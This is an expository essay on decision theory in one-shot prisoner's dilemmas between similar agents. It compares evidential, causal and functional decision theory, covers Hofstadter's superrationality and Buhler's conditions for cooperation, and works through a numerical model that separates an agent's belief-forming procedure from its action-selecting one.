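# Belief-forming and action-selecting procedures in games between similar agents

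## The prisoner's dilemma between similar agents and the theories that disagree about it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. If the players reason alike, they will probably choose alike, even though neither has any influence on the other. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, have argued since at least 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick described a dilemma between twins, about whether this gives either player a reason to cooperate. Another question is what "reasoning alike" has to mean, since an agent has one procedure for forming beliefs from evidence and another for picking an action given those beliefs, and two agents might share only one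 of them.

### The standard game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to work that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher did for the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the version with prison sentences, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with one's accomplice, and confessing as defecting. The prison story is dispensable, since only the payoffs matter. A simple set, with Alice's payoff first and Bob's second, is this:

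| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives her a higher payoff whatever Bob does. The same holds for Bob. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the dominance argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs. Alice does not need to know what Bob wants or whether he is rational.

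Reading the table another way makes the later arithmetic easier. Each player can either take 1 unit for herself or decline it, in which case the other player receives 2. Defecting is taking the unit. A player who takes hers while the other declines gets 1 + 2 = 3, and the remaining cells follow in the same way. The philosopher David Lewis described the dilemma this way in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), with a thousand dollars to take and a million to give.

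### Playing against a twin

Now suppose that Bob is Alice's psychological twin. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe two such players, who are in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Neither player's choice causes the other's, but if Alice's reasoning leads her to cooperate, Bob's leads him to cooperate too. This rules out the two cells of the table in which they act differently, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

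Alice can reason from this that she should cooperate, since 2 is more than 1. She can also reason that she should defect, since nothing she does will alter Bob's choice and she gets 1 more by defecting whatever he chooses. Both arguments look sound, but their conclusions conflict.

Lewis argued that this disagreement is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Lewis observed that a good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her predicament and watch what it does. Bob is such a replica, and Alice gets her million if and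 only if he leaves his thousand, so each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem. Some philosophers dispute this identification (the Stanford Encyclopedia cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez), but the main arguments for and against apply to both puzzles, as do the theories built to settle them.

### Three formulas for expected utility

Followers of the three main theories all maximize expected utility. For each act, they weight the value of every possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, then choose the act with the highest total. They differ over which probability to use. In what follows, *s* is a state of the world (here, whether Bob cooperates) and u(a, s) is the value of doing *a* in that state.

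**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** uses ordinary conditional probability:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Alice evaluates an action *a* by how good an outcome she would expect if she learned that she had done it. If Bob is her exact twin, learning that she had cooperated would make her certain that he had too, an outcome worth 2 to her. Learning that she had defected would make her certain that he had also defected, which is worth only 1, so an EDT agent cooperates.

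**Causal decision theory (CDT)** replaces the conditional probability with a causal one:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(act = a)) · u(a, s)

The *do* notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to *a* directly, recomputing whatever the act causes, and leaving everything else as it was. Bob's choice is not an effect of Alice's, so the probability that he cooperates has the same value, c, whichever act she considers. Cooperating is then worth 2c, while defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c), or 1 + 2c. Defecting is worth exactly 1 more for any value of c, whether Bob is a twin or a stranger. A CDT agent therefore defects, her twin does the same, and each gets 1.

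**Functional decision theory (FDT)** keeps the *do* but moves it:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

Under FDT, Alice sets by hand the output of the mathematical function that she computes in deciding, rather than her physical act. The function takes as inputs P, her probabilities, and G, a graph of what depends on what. Bob computes the same function on the same inputs, so setting its output fixes both moves. Setting it to "cooperate" yields 2 and setting it to "defect" yields 1, so an FDT agent cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two moves *subjunctive dependence* and compare it to a pair of working calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other still showed 7336.

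Unlike CDT, FDT requires supposing that a fixed function returned a different output on the same inputs, which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers have no agreed account of these *logical counterfactuals*, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this their theory's main drawback relative to CDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) also concede that nobody has a full theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. This gap does little harm with exact twins, but it matters a good deal with approximate ones, and theorists disagree about how to treat those cases.

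Wei Dai proposed a related theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the policy (a plan that assigns an act to each thing she might observe) that looks best given what she believed before making any of those observations. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of UDT. In the twin case, where neither player observes anything before choosing, a UDT agent also cooperates.

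EDT and FDT agree about twins, but they disagree about a case that Soares and Levinstein discuss. A homeowner hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will refuse. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is then conclusive evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, since the termites depend neither on the homeowner's act nor on the output of her decision function. In a game between similar players, then, an EDT agent responds to any reliable match between the two choices, whereas an FDT agent's response depends on whether the match comes from a shared computation.

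Lewis held that it is rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be," even if they are certain to decide alike, because each is better off defecting than he would have been had he cooperated. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this dominance argument depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine Alice switching her move. Defecting dominates if we hold Bob's move fixed, but not if we hold fixed the link between the two moves. This seems right, but it also means that dominance can neither establish nor refute CDT.

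Pairs of FDT agents do better than pairs of CDT agents. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it counts against their theory. On their view, which Yudkowsky and Soares associate with James Joyce, some situations reward irrational dispositions, and a rational agent in one of them will end up poorer even though she chose correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards people for the act they can be expected to perform, however they arrive at it, and that anyone can take one box. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

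### How strong the dependence must be

Exact twins are a limiting case. Most players who resemble each other do so imperfectly, and then an EDT agent needs numbers. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates given that I do, and let q be the probability that the other cooperates given that I defect. In the standard game:

V(cooperate) = 2p + 0 · (1 − p) = 2p

V(defect) = 3q + 1 · (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

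So an EDT agent cooperates when 2p > 1 + 2q. Write Δ for p − q, the *dependence* between the two choices. The condition becomes

Δ > 1/2.

Reading the game as taking and giving explains the result. If I cooperate, I give up 1 for certain and raise my probability of receiving 2 from the other player by Δ. The expected gain, 2Δ, exceeds 1 only when Δ exceeds one half.

It follows that the other player's general friendliness is irrelevant. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, so the other player will very likely cooperate whatever I do. Cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so an EDT agent defects. Now suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.05. Most people would call this partner less trustworthy, but cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.1, so an EDT agent cooperates. Δ is 1 for an exact twin, and 0 if my choice is no evidence about the other player's. If a CDT agent used her causal probabilities in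 the same two calculations, p and q would be equal against every opponent who moves independently of her. Δ would then be 0, which is why she never cooperates in this game.

Δ also has a simple interpretation when Alice is unsure whether the players are linked at all. Suppose she gives probability e to the hypothesis that Bob will do exactly as she does, and otherwise thinks that he cooperates with probability c regardless of her choice. If her own choice is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, then p = e + (1 − e)c and q = (1 − e)c, so the difference between them is e. According to EDT, she should cooperate if she thinks the link more likely than not to exist. *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists "significant credence" in such a link as one condition for cooperating, and a reader there complained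 that "significant" was too vague. The word can be made precise for any particular set of payoffs, and in this game it means above one half.

Other payoffs give very different answers. In the twin dilemma as Yudkowsky and Soares set it up, mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. Treating dollars as units of value:

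V(cooperate) = 1,000,000p

V(defect) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 + 1,000,000q

The condition is now Δ > 0.001. Lewis had derived an equivalent threshold for the same payoffs. He averaged two degrees of belief, that the players will match given that I defect and that they will match given that I cooperate, and showed that expected value favors cooperating when this average exceeds 0.5005. The average equals (1 + Δ)/2, so it exceeds 0.5005 exactly when Δ exceeds 0.001. In the standard game, the average would have to exceed 0.75. Lewis commented that even a very imperfect replica will do, and that an ordinary fellow prisoner might well be reliable enough.

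The threshold therefore reflects the stakes as much as the players. Two strangers with a similar upbringing might plausibly have a dependence of one part in a thousand, but a dependence of one half is a strong claim about anyone. Arguments that rely on the dollar version can make cooperation between loosely similar agents look easier than it would be where a partner's cooperation is worth only twice what one gives up by cooperating.

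### Superrationality, and what the players must share

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation without any of these formulas in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He argued that if reasoning alone determines an answer, every rational thinker will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either all rational players will cooperate or all will defect. Each would rather all cooperate than all defect, so each should cooperate. He called reasoners *superrational* if they assume that the others are rational, that the others assume the same, and so on without end.

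Hofstadter expected readers to accuse him of believing in magic, and he had a good answer. In his example, the other players' answers to the division problem are already in sealed envelopes on your desk. If you check your work and correct your own answer from 49 to 39, you change what you believe the envelopes contain without changing their contents. He also asked whether superrational players might do better by randomizing. If both cooperate independently with the same probability x, each player's expected payoff is 1 + x in the standard game (1 + 3x − x² with the payoffs he used). This is highest when x is 1, so they cooperate for certain.

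Hofstadter tried the argument out on twenty friends. Each sent in a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Each pairing paid $5 for defecting alone, $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 apiece, and the six cooperators got $15 apiece. One defector, Sidney Nagel, used CDT reasoning, explaining that his choice would not affect anybody else's and that he might as well treat the rest as fixed. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's idea. He assumed that the others were going through the same mental process as he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then defected because defecting paid more against that many. He had used his own mind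 as evidence about everyone's inclinations but not about how people like him would turn those inclinations into a choice, so in effect he set p equal to q.

The cooperators' reasons did not support Hofstadter's argument either. One flipped a coin, another did not want to appear in print as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about money he had earned by cooperating. Hofstadter had only polled his acquaintances informally, but their answers show that clever people who read the same letter can reach different conclusions. He could reply that ideal reasoners would all reach the same one, but then his argument holds only for ideal reasoners, and anyone facing an actual opponent still has to estimate p and q. With his payoffs, the condition for cooperating is 3p > 1 + 4q, which no longer reduces to a threshold on Δ alone. A player who put q at 0.3 would need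 p above 0.73.

Later work has made the idea more precise without removing this difficulty. Fourny (2017) studies superrational play in symmetric games, which look the same to each player. He shows that the resulting "Hofstadter equilibria" meet two criteria that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass had proposed for players who assume that their strategies are counterfactually interdependent. The result does not establish when two actual agents are entitled to assume this.

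Accounts of twins and replicas differ on how the players must be alike. Hofstadter's players need only be rational and know this of one another. Lewis's perfect replica matches the agent "in the respects relevant to my decision," but he does not list those respects. Soares and Levinstein give the twin the same state of knowledge as the agent, the same ranking of outcomes, and a close approximation of her algorithm. Agents who share a decision rule can still choose differently if their beliefs differ. Suppose that Alice and Bob both follow EDT to the letter, but Alice has good evidence that they are alike while Bob believes he is playing a stranger. Alice cooperates and Bob defects, though both apply the same rule correctly. The FDT formula also allows this, because its function takes the agent's probabilities as an input, and two copies of the function can return different outputs when they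 start from different beliefs.

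## Dividing an agent into a procedure for beliefs and a procedure for actions

EDT, CDT and FDT all select an act using probabilities the agent already has. They do not explain how she should arrive at those probabilities, yet in a game against a similar player, the act they recommend often depends on them. It therefore helps to treat an agent as two procedures, one that forms beliefs and one that uses those beliefs to choose an act.

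The *belief-forming procedure*, E, takes the agent's evidence x and returns a belief state b. The belief state contains all the probabilities she holds when she chooses, including those about the other player. The *action-selecting procedure*, D, takes b and her utility function u and returns an act. In symbols:

b = E(x)

act = D(b, u) = D(E(x), u)

Yudkowsky and Soares describe something like D when they define a decision function as a collection of rules and methods for getting from beliefs and goals to an action. They also note that their formula for EDT does not specify how an agent constructs a consistent set of initial probabilities, which is part of what E does.

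### From evidence to act in the twin game

Suppose experimenters tell Alice that Bob is her psychological twin and show her the payoffs of the standard game. They also give her the record of 100 earlier games between twins. Both players cooperated in 45 of those games, both defected in 45, and one cooperated while the other defected in 10. All of this information is x.

If Alice regards herself and Bob as another pair of the same kind, her E can turn the frequencies in the record into probabilities. Of the 100 players who cooperated, 90 had a partner who also cooperated, so p (the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does) is 0.9. Of the 100 who defected, 10 had a partner who cooperated, so q (the probability that he cooperates given that she defects) is 0.1. Half of all the players cooperated, so her overall probability that Bob will cooperate is 0.5. She also believes that twins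 match because they reason alike, and that neither twin's choice affects the other's. These beliefs make up the part of b that matters here.

How she acts on them depends on D. If D is EDT, cooperating is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, so she cooperates. If D is CDT, she uses the overall probability of 0.5 for both acts, so cooperating is worth 1, defecting is worth 2, and she defects. If D is FDT and she attributes the match entirely to a shared computation, she gets the same figures as the EDT agent and cooperates.

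Suppose Bob has the same evidence and his D is EDT, but his E is different. Bob thinks other people's twins tell him very little about his own. He concludes that his choice is no evidence about Alice's and sets both p and q at 0.5. Cooperating is worth 1 to him and defecting is worth 2, so he defects. An Alice who follows EDT cooperates on the same evidence, so the two players differ only in E.

If two players share E, D, x and u, and neither procedure involves chance, their acts must match. Players can also act alike without sharing all four. Two CDT agents, for example, will both defect in this game whatever they believe about each other, even if they have nothing else in common.

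### Buhler's conditions for cooperation

Jim Buhler relies on this division in a December 2022 LessWrong post on the conditions for superrational cooperation. He calls E the "epistemic algorithm" and D the "decision algorithm", and credits Sylvester Kollin with suggesting the separation. He wanted to know how similar two agents have to be, and in what respects, before they should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

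On his account, Alice cooperates if and only if she has significant credence both that she and Bob are *decision-entangled*, meaning that whatever one of them does in this game, the other does too, and in superrationality, the view that such a link gives her a reason to cooperate. A CDT agent who plays an exact copy of herself can believe that they are decision-entangled and still reject superrationality.

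Buhler then breaks belief in the link into three further beliefs. Alice needs significant credence that:

- she and Bob have compatible decision theories;
- their epistemic algorithms are entangled;
- they have seen compatible evidence.

The agents need compatible theories because otherwise their choices may not be linked. If somebody tells a CDT agent and an EDT agent that their choices are linked, the EDT agent cooperates and the CDT agent defects, so the claim was false. By "compatible" Buhler mostly means similar, and he admits that what counts is somewhat arbitrary. Two theories that look very different may be compatible for this purpose if both allow superrational cooperation, as EDT and FDT do.

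Compatible decision theories are not enough to link two players' decisions. In Buhler's example, Arif and John both follow EDT, and Arif accepts that their theories are compatible but denies that their decisions are linked. He must therefore think something else is missing, and Buhler looks for it in how the players form their beliefs. Beliefs come from running an epistemic algorithm on evidence, so two players' beliefs can diverge because their algorithms differ or because their evidence does. If Arif is rational, he must doubt either that his algorithm is like John's or that his evidence is.

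Buhler counts two epistemic algorithms as entangled when they give similar results from similar inputs in the situation at hand and neither player can unilaterally modify their own algorithm. Two agents could easily meet one of these requirements without the other. A reader of the post objected to focusing on epistemic algorithms at all, arguing that only the resulting beliefs should matter.

Buhler allows the players to be imperfect copies who would decide independently in other situations, as long as their decisions are linked in this game. He treats this link as all or nothing. In a companion appendix, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, he argues that this loses little, because an intermediate credence in a complete link is mathematically equivalent to belief in a partial one.

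The appendix also gives thresholds for games other than the standard one. Whenever each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own act and a part that depends on the other's, Alice should cooperate if her credence in the link exceeds

(what she gains by defecting herself) / (what Bob's cooperation is worth to her).

The threshold is again 1/2 in the standard game, and it is 1/3 if the four payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in Buhler's own example. With Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3), where Γ is the probability that Bob cooperates if there is no link, so it lies between 1/3 and 1/2. In that case Alice has to estimate Γ, and Buhler leaves open how she should do so.

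These thresholds apply to the link as a whole, which requires all three narrower conditions to hold. If Alice gives each condition a probability of 0.75 and treats them as independent, the probability that all three hold is only about 0.42, so she should defect in the standard game. She would need to give each roughly 0.8 to reach the threshold. The conditions are probably not independent, since people who weigh evidence alike may well also favor the same decision theory, and this raises the joint probability. But the joint probability can never exceed the lowest of the three. So an agent can have significant credence in each of Buhler's conditions and still have too little credence in the link to justify cooperating.

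Another reader worried that talk of compatible theories would make any two CDT agents count as entangled just because both defect. Buhler replied that a CDT agent is linked to her exact copy but very probably not to a random CDT agent, because in the random pairing neither player's reasoning depends on the other's. This seems right, and it means that two players who choose differently were not completely linked, while two who choose the same may or may not have been.

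### Sharing a theory and sharing a procedure

People who all accept superrationality may still defect against one another. In one online exchange, a supporter of superrationality told another supporter to expect defection in a one-shot dilemma between them, because the first did not believe that their choices were correlated. The first supporter asked how a shared commitment to superrationality could be enough for cooperation if this was possible.

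DiGiovanni (2023) gives a more general version of the point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a forum post about bargaining between advanced AI systems. It addresses the hope that such systems will all make fair demands, because each will reason that its own decision to be fair settles what the others decide. DiGiovanni replies that agents who consult the same decision theory as an ideal may still follow different decision procedures. They may model the problem differently, find different evidence about each other salient, or approximate ideal Bayesian reasoning in different ways. (An ideal Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for every hypothesis and revises them all by the rules of probability as evidence comes in.)

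Each of these differences can change the outcome of the standard game. When Scott Buresh modelled the players in Hofstadter's poll, he assumed they were alike, but he did not extend this assumption to their final choices. If he had, he would have arrived at different values for p and q.

To illustrate salience, suppose Alice and Bob know that they had the same teacher and that they have often disagreed. Alice thinks mainly of the teacher and puts p at 0.8 and q at 0.2. Bob thinks mainly of the disagreements and puts p at 0.7 and q at 0.3. If both follow EDT, Alice cooperates because cooperating is worth 1.6 to her and defecting 1.4, while Bob defects because his values are reversed.

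Approximation matters most near the threshold between defecting and cooperating. If a complete calculation would put the dependence between two players' choices at 0.52, a player whose shortcut gives 0.48 will defect, while one whose shortcut overestimates the dependence will cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related distinction between which theory an agent follows and how she follows it. Her model of the world might be a loose collection of beliefs and intuitions, a full probability distribution, or an approximation stored in a neural network. They point out that the EDT formula can be read as a constraint on the probabilities an agent uses to evaluate acts, as advice about what information she needs and how to use it, or as a step-by-step algorithm that a person or machine could carry out. When two people say they both follow EDT, they usually mean something closer to the constraint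 or the advice. Even if they mean the algorithm, they have described only D, because the algorithm has to get its probabilities from something else.

However, differences in how agents work do not always matter. Two agents who apply EDT without error to the same b and u will assign the same value to every act, whatever steps they take. So for flawless reasoners with the same beliefs and goals, sharing a theory is almost as good as sharing a procedure.

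It is only almost as good because a theory can permit more than one act. When the dependence in the standard game is exactly one half, cooperating and defecting tie under EDT, and something outside the theory has to break the tie. Soares and Levinstein discuss a case in which CDT leaves more open. Death, a perfect predictor, has already chosen the city where he expects to find the agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. CDT favors fleeing if she is sure she will stay, and staying if she is sure she will flee. Among causal decision theorists, James Joyce holds that she may end up doing either, while Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT settles only what she should believe about her choice. On both views, two CDT agents with the same beliefs could go to different cities without either making a mistake.

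DiGiovanni grants that very capable agents may converge on the most effective way of reasoning about many problems, but doubts that they will do so for bargaining. The best bargaining method depends on whom an agent is likely to face, and agents with different histories or priors will have prepared for different opponents. This argument applies at least partly to the prisoner's dilemma. An agent who has mostly dealt with near-copies of herself has good reason to take a new player's resemblance to her as a sign that they will choose alike. An agent who has mostly dealt with strangers has much less reason to do so, though both may be reasoning as well as anyone could from their starting points.

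### Where the line between the procedures falls

The division into E and D looks clean on paper, but some parts of an agent's reasoning could go on either side.

Two agents can revise probabilities by the same rule and still differ in E if they start with different priors. E as defined above takes only evidence as its input, so the prior has to be part of E. Suppose Alice and Bob each see evidence that is four times as likely if their choices are linked as if they are not. Alice starts with a probability of 1/2 for the link and moves to 0.8, while Bob starts with 1/10 and moves to about 0.31. If both follow EDT in the standard game and take their own choice to be no evidence about whether the link exists, Alice cooperates and Bob defects. One could instead make the prior a separate input and say that they share a procedure. This would not change their behavior, but it would make it much easier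 for two agents to count as forming beliefs alike.

The EDT formula in Yudkowsky and Soares takes the prior and the observations as separate inputs to the decision function, so D does the updating. An EDT agent gets the same answer whether she updates first and then compares acts or does both in one step, but for other theories the order matters. In Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing two full boxes. An EDT agent who sees both boxes full takes both, because she now knows what they contain. An FDT agent leaves the thousand, as she would have committed herself to doing before she looked, so her D must take her earlier probabilities as well as her current ones. The simple pipeline, in which evidence shapes b and D receives only the result, therefore suits EDT better than FDT or UDT.

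**Beliefs about dependence.** An FDT agent also needs the graph G of what depends on what. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of moves, but Alice thinks their moves tend to match because of a shared computation, while Bob thinks their habits happen to coincide. If both follow FDT, Alice may cooperate while Bob defects. G is best counted as part of b, and Soares and Levinstein show how to do this by having the agent assign probabilities to hypotheses about what would happen if her algorithm returned each possible act. The scenarios she imagines while comparing acts belong to D. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which the agent makes from her beliefs but does not believe.

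D can only choose an act that it considers. In a variant of the Damascus case, which Soares and Levinstein take from Arif Ahmed, a stranger offers to sell the agent a coin for $1, and Death cannot predict how it will land. If she flips the coin to choose her city, she has an even chance of surviving. Otherwise, she dies for certain. An EDT or FDT agent who considers using the coin will buy it, but another agent with the same theory might hear the offer and never think of using the coin to escape. It seems natural for b to include the facts about which acts are available, and for D to determine which of those acts to evaluate. Two agents could then agree completely about their situation and differ only in how widely they search their options.

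**Unfinished calculations.** Suppose Alice has a complete description of how Bob decides but has not yet worked out what he will do. She could work it out by thinking more, without further evidence. Until then, her b can contain a probability for the result, just as mathematicians have views about unproved conjectures. But if E had to finish every calculation that her evidence allows, it would work out what her own D would return before D started, and beliefs about one's own act raise their own difficulties. E therefore has to stop somewhere. A workable rule is to treat whatever the agent has worked out before she begins to compare acts as part of b, and to assign later calculation to D. Two agents with the same evidence and methods can then have different belief states because one of them stopped thinking sooner.

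Even this rule assumes that belief formation ends before choice begins, which is not so in Joyce's version of CDT. His agent treats her own expected-utility calculation as new information, revises her probabilities accordingly, and repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing. E and D therefore alternate, and the relevant b is the one reached at the end of this process.

Soares and Levinstein separate the decision algorithm, D, from the agent's beliefs and utilities. They describe an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", so two people with very different beliefs can run the same algorithm. However, the FDT formula concerns the algorithm's output on one agent's own P and G, and in their example Death has access to the agent's inputs as well as a copy of her decision function.

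The more detail an agent takes into account in a decision, the fewer other agents tend to share her inputs. If Alice reduces her situation to four payoffs and an estimate of how similar Bob is to her, many other agents could easily be using the same few numbers. If she also takes into account her mood and an argument she had that morning, hardly any other agents will have the same inputs.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum has argued from similar considerations that the boundary has no single correct place. It is often unclear which information a decision algorithm already has and which it leaves for its chosen policy to respond to. The algorithm must set aside enough of each agent's private information for the agents to coordinate, but keep enough to reach a decision with limited time and memory. The right balance differs between groups of agents. The commenter therefore suggested drawing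 the boundary around the agents' *common knowledge* of each other, meaning what they all know, all know that they all know, and so on. One could package this knowledge as an "adjudicator", a single decision algorithm that belongs to no individual agent and that each agent can allow to influence its actions.

Suppose Alice and Bob have common knowledge of the payoffs and of having had the same teacher. Their adjudicator uses only this common knowledge. Alice and a third player, Carol, would have a different adjudicator because their common knowledge is different. An advantage of this proposal is that two agents are much more likely to have some common knowledge than to have common knowledge of each other's entire decision algorithms. But Alice still has to decide how far to follow the adjudicator, and if she privately suspects that Bob will ignore it, she must use her own D to decide. The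 commenter replies that how much influence each agent gives the adjudicator can also be common knowledge, but this is a strong assumption when the players cannot communicate.

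## How much each procedure contributes to the correlation between choices

However we separate E from D, two players may share both procedures, one of them, or neither. What Alice can infer about Bob's act from her own differs in each case. For simplicity, suppose that both players have the same evidence and utilities, and that neither procedure involves chance.

### The four combinations

If Alice and Bob share both E and D and have the same evidence, they form the same beliefs and choose the same act. Alice may not yet know which act this will be, but when she learns what she will do, she also learns what Bob will do, so Δ is 1. If their evidence differed, their choices might be no more correlated than those of two players who share only D.

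Players who share only D apply the same rule to beliefs that may differ, so one may cooperate while the other defects. They will still make the same choice if their beliefs fall on the same side of the threshold, as when two EDT agents estimate the dependence between them at 0.9 and 0.6. Alice learns from her own act how D responds to her beliefs. This is evidence about Bob's act only if he has the same beliefs, or beliefs that D treats the same way.

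Players who share only E have the same beliefs but may act on them differently. An outsider who watches many such pairs could still see a strong correlation between their choices. Suppose half of all pairs have seen evidence that makes them trusting, and the other half evidence that makes them wary. Trusting players cooperate 90% of the time and wary players 10% of the time. Once the evidence is fixed, the two members of a pair choose independently, because their action-selecting procedures have nothing in common. Across all pairs, a cooperator's partner cooperates 82% of the time and a defector's partner 18% of the time, a difference of 0.64.

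If Alice did not know whether she was trusting or wary, her own act would be evidence about her state of mind, and so about Bob's. An EDT agent in that position would cooperate. But if she knows that she is trusting, she already assigns a probability of 0.9 to Bob cooperating, and her own act doesn't change that. Δ is then 0 for her, so she defects.

If the players share neither procedure, their choices can still match, but only by coincidence. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 90% of the time will make the same choice in 82% of games, even though neither choice gives any information about the other. How often two players match is therefore a poor guide to Δ.

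### A model with both procedures

The following model puts numbers on these combinations. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a result from the literature.

Suppose E can return several belief states, and call the one Alice now holds b₁. Each player's E returns b₁ with probability s. With probability m, a common cause, such as the same training and the same evidence, makes the two players' results coincide. Otherwise the results are independent. Given that Alice holds b₁, the probability that Bob holds it too is

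π = m + (1 − m)s.

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers the chance that Bob arrives at b₁ on his own.

Bob runs Alice's D with probability ρ. Alice knows that she holds b₁, but she has not yet worked out what D returns on it. The derivation also needs these assumptions:

- Whether Bob holds b₁ is independent of whether he runs D.
- Alice's act is no evidence about either of these things.
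- If Bob holds other beliefs or runs another procedure, his act is independent of hers, and he cooperates with some probability c.
- D returns the same act for both players when both hold b₁.

With probability ρπ, Bob runs D on b₁ and does whatever Alice does. In the remaining cases he cooperates with probability c whatever she does. So

p = ρπ + (1 − ρπ)c

q = (1 − ρπ)c

Δ = p − q = ρπ.

Let s be 1/3 and ρ be 0.9. If m is 0.4, then π is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6, and Δ is 0.54. This is above the standard game's threshold of one half, so Alice cooperates if she is an EDT agent. If m is 0.25, then π is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, and Δ is 0.45, so she defects. If c is 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.54 and defecting 1.46 in the first case, compared with 1.45 and 1.55 in the second. Her choice switches at m = 1/3. Alice is equally confident in both cases that Bob decides as she does, so her choice differs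 only because he is less likely to have arrived at her beliefs in the second case.

The four combinations are the extreme settings of the model. Here a shared E means the players are certain to hold the same beliefs (m = 1), and an unshared E means they can hold the same beliefs only by coincidence (m = 0).

| | E shared | E not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **D shared (ρ = 1)** | Δ = 1 | Δ = s = 1/3 |
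| **D not shared (ρ = 0)** | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0 |

Without a shared D, Δ is 0 however alike the players' beliefs are, but without a shared E, Δ falls only to s, because Bob may happen to hold b₁ anyway. Sharing E therefore raises Δ more when Alice's beliefs are unusual. When ρ is 0.9 and s is 1/3, raising m from 0 to 1 raises Δ from 0.3 to 0.9. If nearly everyone in her position holds b₁, so that s is 0.9, the same change raises Δ only from 0.81 to 0.9.

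Like Buhler's conditions, Bob's beliefs and his D are probably not independent, but dropping the independence assumption makes little difference to the two examples. The probability that Bob both holds b₁ and runs D is at most the smaller of ρ and π, and at least ρ + π − 1. When π is 0.5, Δ is therefore between 0.4 and 0.5, so cooperating is never better than defecting. When π is 0.6, Δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, so cooperating is never worse.

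The results are more sensitive to the assumption that Bob's act is otherwise independent of Alice's. Bob might run D on slightly different beliefs and get the same answer, because D ignores the difference. If this happens with probability k whenever he runs D on other beliefs, Δ becomes ρ(π + (1 − π)k). With π at 0.5, a k of 0.2 raises Δ from 0.45 to 0.54, and the EDT agent cooperates instead of defecting. The choices of players with different beliefs are therefore more likely to be correlated if D responds only to broad features of a situation. Δ falls if everyone who does not run D runs a contrary rule, which returns the other act on b₁. It is then ρπ − (1 − ρ)π, which is 0.48 when π is 0.6, and the EDT agent defects.

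### The tickle defence

In this model, Alice knows what she believes. Defenders of EDT have long relied on a similar assumption to deal with cases where the theory seems to lead to bad choices. Ahmed discusses a well-known example in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking does not cause cancer. Since smoking is a sign of the lesion, EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, even though abstaining would not protect her.

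According to the *tickle defence*, a lesion would most plausibly make people smoke by making them want to. Susan can notice this desire, or "tickle", before she decides. The desire is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she has noticed it, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence. The desire is said to *screen off* the act from the lesion. EDT therefore allows her to smoke, as CDT does.

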